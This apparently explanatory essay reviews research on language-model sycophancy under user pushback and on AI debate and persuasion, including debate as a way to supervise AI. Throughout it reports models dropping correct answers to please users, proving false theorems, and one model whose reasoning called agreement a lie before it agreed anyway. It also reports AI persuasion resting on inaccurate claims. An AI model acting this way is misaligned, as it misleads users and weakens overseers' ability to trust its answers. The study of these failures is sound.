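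Like a verifier of proofs, a model responding to criticism has to be judged on how often it accepts both good and bad corrections. A model that accepts 90% of good corrections and 80% of bad ones seems open to criticism, but its agreement is almost no evidence that the critic is right. If another model accepts 60% of good corrections and 10% of bad ones, its agreement makes the odds that the critic is right six times higher.

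#### Ten models and four doubts about a diagnosis

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, tested ten models on 897 clinical cases that required a diagnosis and 1,000 medical research questions with the possible answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". A simulated user then objected in four successive turns, first expressing mild confusion, then repeating its point or raising a related misconception, then offering a personal anecdote, and finally expressing open scepticism. The table shows how often six of the models kept their original answer throughout.

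| Model | Diagnoses kept | Research answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 14.3% |

The two Claude models changed more than half of their diagnoses after the first message, which only expressed confusion. Kim and colleagues count every change as sycophancy, including changes from a wrong answer. On the research questions, where they could check which answers were right, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones.

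Kim and colleagues conclude that models defend wrong answers more confidently than correct ones, but there may be a simpler explanation. They also noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it, which a model can do whatever the user argues. If "maybe" was usually wrong, that habit alone would make wrong answers look better defended.

### The wording of an objection

A model may also change its answer just because it is asked again. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) measured this by running every conversation twice, with and without the user's objection, and subtracting one rate of changed answers from the other. They tested eleven models on 240 short moral stories and also gave six of them a set of arithmetic problems.

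On the moral stories, the results depended on whether the user stated an opposing opinion or only disputed the answer. GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild dispute. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.01), so a single sycophancy score can't show which model changes its answer more readily.

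Opposing opinions changed models' answers most often on the stories that were hardest for them to decide. When Claude Sonnet 5's own repeated answers were split, an opposing opinion raised the rate at which it changed its answer by 91.7 percentage points, though only ten stories were this close. When its 21 initial answers all agreed, the increase was 17.5 points. Some of that difference is reasonable, because an objection should have more effect on a close question. Opposing opinions didn't change Claude Opus 5's answers, even on close questions.

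Huang and Zhang found two very different kinds of behaviour on the arithmetic problems, which had right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% after most of the polite objections. When it recalculated, it usually reached the correct answer. A stated opinion made it drop wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any new calculation, and it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones. A test that counted only changed answers would score Sonnet correcting itself the same as Haiku giving in.

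A model can also be less likely to give up an answer when the conversation already contains an argument for it, whether or not the argument is valid. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a full calculation as if it were the model's own, sometimes with an error in one round. Under two wordings of a dispute, the model was less likely to give up the wrong answer when it came with the flawed calculation than when it appeared alone. The model still corrected the flawed calculation in 57% of replies under one wording and 38% under the other, and abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%, respectively.

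### Twenty-five rounds of disagreement

Most tests stop after a few objections. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) continued for up to 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user who never conceded and had to make a new argument each time, using one of 23 listed fallacies or plain disagreement. Half of the 200 opening questions contained a false assumption, and the other half asked for advice based on a stereotype. The tested model "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim or the stereotype as a general truth in its own voice.

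| Model | False assumptions, by turn 5 | By turn 25 | Stereotypes, by turn 5 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false assumptions include between 2 and 8 questions per model on which the model did not state the truth to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own. A person labelled 100 of the replies and agreed with its verdict on 88.

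Pressure was much more effective when the simulated user replied to what the model had just written instead of following a fixed script of objections. Within five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in on 50% of the false assumptions with adaptive replies and 20% with the script. The model's position weakened after 44.3% of the turns that used emotional appeals, about twice the rate for plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose when to make these appeals, so emotion may not have caused the difference.

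The last columns don't estimate how often models capitulate in ordinary use, since few people would argue about traffic lights for 25 rounds. They do show that a model that holds out for five turns may still give in later. GPT-5.6 Terra collapsed on 25 questions by turn 5 and on another 40 after that, although the later messages came from the same mistaken user and should have counted for very little. *SPINE* never has the user argue for the correct answer, so, like the 2023 experiment, it would give a perfect score to a model that answered correctly and then ignored every objection.

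### Proving false theorems

A user can also mislead a model by asking it to prove something false. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make 501 false but plausible statements. A former olympiad medallist revised the statements and removed those that were meaningless or too easy to detect. One USAMO problem, for example, is to prove that every polynomial meeting certain conditions has a non-real root. The altered version is to prove that every such polynomial has only real roots. The polynomial x² + 1 meets the conditions but has no real roots, so it refutes the altered statement.

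GPT-5 did best, offering a proof of the false statement 28.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 70.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The other replies rejected the statement or restored the original. A model graded the replies, and its grades matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 240.

Models accepted false statements more often when the mathematics was too hard for them. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 20.8% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it couldn't. So part of what *BrokenMath* calls sycophancy is probably a failure to detect that the statement is false. A model that misses the error and gets stuck trying to prove the statement may write a bad proof for the same reasons as the models in the USAMO study.

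Later models are much better at competition mathematics, so a test of this kind now needs harder statements. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such test, BrokenArXiv, which is based on new research papers. Models must try to prove a claim that a paper's main result refutes, such as an old conjecture.

### Why models give way

The most common explanation is that developers train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer rewards the assistant for answers it rates highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, this training rewards agreement. Fanous and colleagues cite evidence from Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that both people and preference models sometimes favoured agreement with the user over accuracy.

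Wang and colleagues suggest how this might produce the apologies they saw. The people training a model want it to admit its mistakes and apologise. But a model that couldn't solve the problem may not understand what its mistake was. It could then learn to apologise whenever a user objects, without checking whether the objection is right. The stock phrases in ChatGPT's replies fit this explanation, but Wang and colleagues could not test it because they had no access to ChatGPT's training.

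Comparing a model before and after training would give stronger evidence, and Tang and colleagues did this with Olmo 3 7B, a small open model. It collapsed on 8% of the stereotypes before assistant training and 44% after. But the version without assistant training often just repeated the same reply, which the judge counted as holding its position, so the 8% rate is poor evidence that it could resist pressure.

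Another proposed cause is that models give contrary advice too much weight, whoever it comes from. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind researchers, mainly tested Google's Gemma 3 12B. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had picked the same option or the other one. They had invented this second model, so they could give it any accuracy.

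When there are two options and the adviser's accuracy is known, a model should switch only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the model is. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, the model should switch only if it was less than 70% sure of its original answer.

| Stated accuracy of the opposing advice | Gemma should switch if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more than half the time if its confidence was below |
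|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that was right 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, often changed answers that Gemma had given with 70% confidence. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, compared with about 1.1 times for supporting advice.

These figures come from trials in which the researchers hid Gemma's first answer from it. When the answer was visible, as it is in an ordinary chat, opposing advice changed 39% of Gemma's answers instead of 85%. But the advice still had about twice the effect it should have had, after allowing for Gemma's increased confidence from seeing its own answer. This may be why the same model can seem both stubborn and easily swayed.

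A tendency to please the user does not explain these results well, because the user expressed no opinion about the answer. However, training on human preferences could have caused Gemma to overweight criticism. Running the latitude test on one model before and after that training would show whether it did.

### Does capitulation show a lack of understanding?

Wang and colleagues argued that a model that understood a solution should be able to defend it, so giving in when challenged casts doubt on whether it understood. But a model might agree with the user while still representing the right answer internally.

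Some of their own results support the second reading, since ChatGPT's ability to recognise a wrong solution did little to help it resist one. Before the conversations, they showed ChatGPT the user's wrong solutions and asked whether they were correct. For the word problems, it rejected 64% of them. When it later discussed the problems whose wrong solutions it had rejected, it still failed on 37.4%, only slightly below its overall failure rate of 41.6%.

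*BrokenMath* offers similar evidence. When Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check whether a statement was correct before trying to prove it, its rate of false proofs roughly halved, falling by 34.4 percentage points. The instruction contains no mathematics, so in those cases the model could evidently detect the problem but had not looked for it, which is a little different from knowing that the statement is false and writing a proof anyway.

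Petrov and colleagues also report that a small model, Qwen3-4B, tried to disprove the false statements in 97.7% of cases when asked to. They take this as clear evidence of sycophancy. But the figure includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a model that couldn't tell which statements were true could get the same score by following the prompt.

*SPINE* has the most direct evidence, from the reasoning that models write before they reply. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight, when they detect metal. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained this correctly and held its position for eleven turns before agreeing with the user. In its reasoning before that reply, it wrote that agreeing would be a lie and that it would add a correction, but the reply didn't include one. When DeepSeek V4 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave in to a false assumption, the correct position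 was still in the written reasoning 83% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 5.

Tang and colleagues infer that models choose to please the user. DeepSeek's plan to correct a lie is hard to interpret any other way, but the percentages are weaker evidence. The model had stated the correct position earlier in the conversation, so its reasoning could repeat that position without relying on it. Written reasoning can also misrepresent what led to the reply. In other tests, the reasoning itself yielded to the user. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined five models that process both images and text, and the reasoning of one, Mistral-Small-4, was sycophantic 61.4% of the time under a single message of pressure.

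Giving in to pushback is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't understand an answer, though on hard problems a lack of understanding probably contributes. Several experiments could show whether a model gives in because it doesn't understand the answer or for another reason.

One way to test whether a model has been persuaded or is only complying is to make it use the answer after it has given in. Once ChatGPT has agreed that Greta has 480 brownies left, someone could ask how many boxes of a dozen she needs. An answer of four would mean that it was still working with 48, but forty would be harder to interpret, since the model might still be going along with the same user. The researchers could therefore have it write a private note to a third person, who asks what was wrong with the user's argument. A model that had merely complied should be able to point out that 66 brownies are just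 66 brownies, while one that had been persuaded, or had never understood the problem, should not be able to.

Starting a new conversation would be less informative because it would show that the model can still solve the problem, which the researchers already knew, but not what the model represented when it gave in.

Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni designed a test called PARROT that measures how likely a model is to give the right answer and how likely it is to give a false one that an authority recommends. This can detect a shift towards the false answer before the model's reply changes. But the test measures the probability of what the model will write, which would shift in the same direction whether the model had changed its mind or was only complying.

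Examining a model's internal activity could help show whether it still uses its original answer after changing it in response to an objection. Researchers could first learn to recognise the activity that represents an answer in conversations where nobody objects, then look for it after the model has changed its answer. They would need to compare conversations that mention 48 as the right answer with others that mention it as a wrong one, or they might detect only that the number had come up. They could then replace the representation of 48 with that of another number, as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California. If this changed the number of boxes in the model's next calculation, the model would still have been using 48 after it had changed its answer to 480.

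How developers should respond depends on why a model gives in. If it complies while still representing the right answer internally, teaching it more mathematics won't help much, and developers should change what they reward. If it gives in because it can't tell a good objection from a bad one, rewarding it for standing firm would make it defend its wrong answers too.

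## Debating contests: what winning an argument shows

In the pushback experiments, a user argued for a wrong answer and the model had to judge the argument. In a debating contest, the model argues and somebody else judges. There are four common ways to score such a contest:

- a vote, in which the audience takes sides before and after the debate, and the side that gains more support wins;
- ratings, in which people score the speeches for quality;
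- change of opinion, in which people say how strongly they agree with a claim before and after hearing the case for it;
- judge accuracy, in which judges choose between answers to a question whose right answer the researchers know.

Only judge accuracy measures truth. A speaker who convinces everybody of something false can get a perfect score on the other three.

### Project Debater and the audience vote

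On 11 February 2019, Project Debater, a system IBM had been developing since 2012, argued for subsidising preschools in a debate in San Francisco. Its opponent, Harish Natarajan, had won the European universities championship and reached a world final. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes and a two-minute summary (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, *An autonomous debating system*, Nature, 2021).

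Project Debater worked differently from today's chatbots. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences that supported or opposed the motion. It also had a store of general arguments that people had written or edited, such as that banning something creates a black market. To rebut Natarajan, it listed claims he might make, checked his speech for them and picked a matching reply. It then grouped its material by theme and fitted it into a template.

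Before the debate, 79% of the audience favoured subsidies and 13% opposed them, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019). Afterwards, 62% were in favour and 30% against. Natarajan gained 17 percentage points and won, although most of the audience still disagreed with him.

The debate series Intelligence Squared counts votes the same way, as its moderator explains in Slate's *John Donvan of Intelligence Squared U.S* (2015). The rule favours the side that starts with less support. Slonim and colleagues point out that Project Debater could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over at most 87%.

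A debater can win even if the audience ignores the speeches. Suppose a fifth of the people with an opinion choose a side again by tossing a coin. Support for subsidies then falls from 79% to 72.4% and opposition rises from 13% to 19.6%, so Natarajan wins by 6.6 points. To produce his actual gain, just over half of the people with an opinion would have to toss a coin, so his speeches probably made a difference too. Open to Debate's *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (2022), an analysis of the series' votes, found that positions that start out unpopular are more likely to gain support.

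Synced (2019) reports that almost 60% of the same audience said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, compared with 20% for Natarajan. A live vote also depends on delivery, which Los Angeles Times' *IBM artificial intelligence system debates a human and loses* (2019) describes as the biggest advantage a human had over the system.

#### Ratings on 78 motions

One debate is weak evidence of ability, so Slonim and colleagues also tested Project Debater on 78 motions. Fifteen people rated each opening speech from 1 to 5 without knowing where it came from. Project Debater scored higher than every other automatic system and slightly lower than expert human debaters.

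To test the system beyond its opening speech, the researchers had 20 people read Project Debater's first speech on each motion, a human expert's speech for the other side, and Project Debater's next speech. The readers rated how much they agreed that Project Debater had given a "decent performance", and the average was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions. Nobody rated a human debater's two speeches in the same way, so this result does not show how close the system came to an expert over a whole debate.

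Some of its mistakes suggest that it could produce a passable speech without understanding the topic. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, for example, it included arguments about livestock. Its ratings also tended to be higher when its speeches were longer. In a separate set of 36 motions, its speeches totalled an average of 1,496 words on the motions where it scored highest and 793 where it scored lowest.

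### AI against debate champions and canvassers

Seven years after Natarajan's win, language models were more persuasive than champion debaters, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a person or a model arguing for it, typically for about 14 minutes. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

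The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

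The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching increased their effect by about one point, which is within the margin of error, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

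The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages as short and slow as the debaters'. The debaters averaged 54 words in 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI sent 294 words almost at once. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Together with the effect of the restriction, this suggests that the AI beat the champions mainly by supplying more information, not by reasoning better. But the correlation does not prove that the claims changed people's minds, and the restriction reduced speed, length and the number of claims at once, so its effect cannot be attributed to claims alone.

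#### Were the claims true?

Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to check the claims against web searches. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A large change of opinion in this experiment is therefore poor evidence that the persuader had the facts right.

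*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how persuasive models were when arguing for true and false claims. They were equally persuasive for both when people were unsure of the answer. Arguments for false claims were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. This protected only a minority, because people gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

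#### From opinions to donations

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising funds for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The sums were small and the canvassers had to work by text, so the threefold advantage may not hold for larger gifts or in-person conversations.

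Most of the effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Participants in these experiments heard from one persuader, with no opponent to point out errors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argue that an opponent could make a contest favour the truth. They wanted to help people supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In their proposal, two AI systems, each aiming only to win, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

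Their central claim is that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, each system's best strategy is to tell the truth.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose a liar claims that there are 78,499 primes up to a million, when there are 78,498. The judge cannot count them all, so the liar has to say how many are in each half of the range. The true numbers are 41,538 and 36,960. If the liar's two numbers add up to 78,499, at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a half with a wrong number, and the liar has to split that half too. After at most 20 splits, the two sides disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test that one number. If the debater had been honest, the opponent would have found no wrong number to pick.

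#### The argument in complexity theory

In the class NP, a judge can quickly check a certificate for every "yes" answer. If H is the judge's procedure, q the question and x the certificate, the answer is "yes" when

∃x H(q, x),

which means that some x makes the judge accept. In a debate with one reply, it becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

The first debater now needs a statement x that convinces the judge for every reply y the opponent could give. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow up to some fixed power of the question's size, a judge who can make only quick checks can in theory settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more.

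Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy because the proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes in quick checks.

#### What the argument assumes

The honest debater has to be able to find the lie, which in the prime-counting example means knowing the correct count for every range that comes up. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original argument can require the honest side to do an exponential amount of computation. They designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial amount, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially more.

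A related difficulty is the "obfuscated argument", a long argument in which the honest debater knows there must be an error but can't find it. The judge may then take the lack of a rebuttal as a sign that the argument is sound.

The judge also has to understand the last disputed point and decide it fairly. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. The debaters must also be unable to fake their evidence. For example, two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

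What a win shows also depends on the rules. Competitive debaters lose credit for leaving any of their opponent's points unanswered, which rewards making many points. Under the 2018 proposal, a debater can win by refuting just one point, so a debater who made 37 claims, as the AI did in the typical conversation with Hackenburg's participants, would give the opponent 37 chances to find a false one.

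A first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and it identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it, the honest player won 88.9% of the games. Without that requirement, the honest player won 74.4%. The result supports the central claim in a game where nobody can fake the evidence, but the players made no arguments in words.

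### Judges who had not read the story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in ordinary language. They used difficult questions about science fiction stories, each question with a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge, a person or another model, had not read the story. A program marked the debaters' quotations as verified if they matched the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

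For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story and argued for the right answer half the time. Both arrangements had the same 900-word limit. Other judges saw only the question and the two answers, so they would have been right 50% of the time by guessing.

| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
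| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This raised the accuracy of model judges in debates, because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but lowered their accuracy when they heard from a single adviser. The result is good evidence for the central claim of Irving and colleagues, and it suggests that greater persuasive skill is more dangerous when there is no opponent.

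The human judges also had a fairly good sense of when to trust their verdicts. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and got 94% of those right. Letting them question the debaters after each round did not make their verdicts more accurate.

The design depended on verified quotations, because without them a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out. Many real disputes have no such text to quote. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the story, so the experiment does not show whether people could judge a debate whose arguments were too difficult for them to follow.

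#### When debate did not help

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments on the same collection of questions, in which people debated for only one or two turns and judges did not become significantly more accurate. Khan and colleagues add that the 2023 study found no benefit when models debated.

Weak debaters may be part of the explanation, because a debater has to be competent to protect the judge from an opponent's wrong answer. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common problem was that the debater with the right answer had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

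Debaters may also argue better for what they already believe, as the full title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) states. This favours the truth when their beliefs are true, but if two copies of a model share a mistaken belief, the copy defending it has the advantage.

### When both debaters expect to win

A debater that could tell when it was losing would be useful to a judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested whether ten models from early 2025 or before could do this. The models debated six policy motions. After each of its three speeches, a model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own victory. The table shows the average bets in three versions of the experiment, each with 60 debates.

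| Opponent | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy, with the chance of winning stated as 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%. Yet in 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up rating their own chance above 75%. Across all 240 debates, including a fourth version with public bets, both sides ended above 50% in 61.7% of cases, coincidentally the same figure.

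Prasad and Nguyen call this mathematically impossible. The two estimates can't both be correct, but a single case doesn't prove that either model reasoned badly. Each had seen its own closing speech and not its opponent's, so each might have had some reason for optimism. The averages are better evidence, because the models' average confidence started above 50% and rose during the debates. Half of all debaters lose, so well-judged confidence has to average 50% over many debates, whatever each side knows. That average should also stay at 50% as the debates go on, because an argument that improves one side's chances reduces the other's by the same amount.

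The models seem to have treated their bets as probabilities, even though the prompt told them to think of the bets as dollars. Models told that their chance of winning was 50% opened with an average bet of 50. The distinction matters because someone betting dollars might sensibly stake the full 100 on an even bet with a 60% chance of winning, so a high bet would not necessarily show overconfidence.

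People show this kind of overconfidence too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average. The contrast with the pushback experiments, where models often gave up right answers when a user objected, is more surprising. A model may respond to an objection partly according to its role, conceding to a user it is supposed to help and resisting an opponent it is supposed to beat. In both cases, its confidence depends too little on how good the objection is.

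### What a win would need to show more

Winning by vote, rating or change of opinion is evidence that a system can persuade that kind of audience, on those topics and in that medium. By this standard, the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested are better than champions at persuading strangers by text. A contest can support a claim about reasoning or truth only if its questions have known answers, so that researchers can count how often the better-supported side wins.

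The debaters also have to swap sides. Suppose system A beats system B in 70% of debates when A has the right answers, and in 40% when A has the wrong ones. A wins 55% on average, so it is only slightly more persuasive than B. The right answer wins 70% and 60% of the debates in the two arrangements, so the judges are right 65% of the time. Without the swap, an observer would see only A's 70% and might credit A with an advantage that came mostly from having the right answers.

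Finally, the opponent has to be able to expose errors. A judge who hears only a polished case may miss its flaws, just as a verifier may miss the faulty step in a convincing but invalid proof. The judge's task is much easier if the opponent can find the faulty step and point it out. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in one side's case and measuring how often the opponent finds them and how often the judge then changes the verdict.

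*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate to train an AI research agent not to sabotage its work. The developer would have to show that the agent had become good at debate and, separately, that being good at debate meant it was mostly honest. Winning debates is evidence for the first claim, but it supports the second only if dishonest debaters usually lose.
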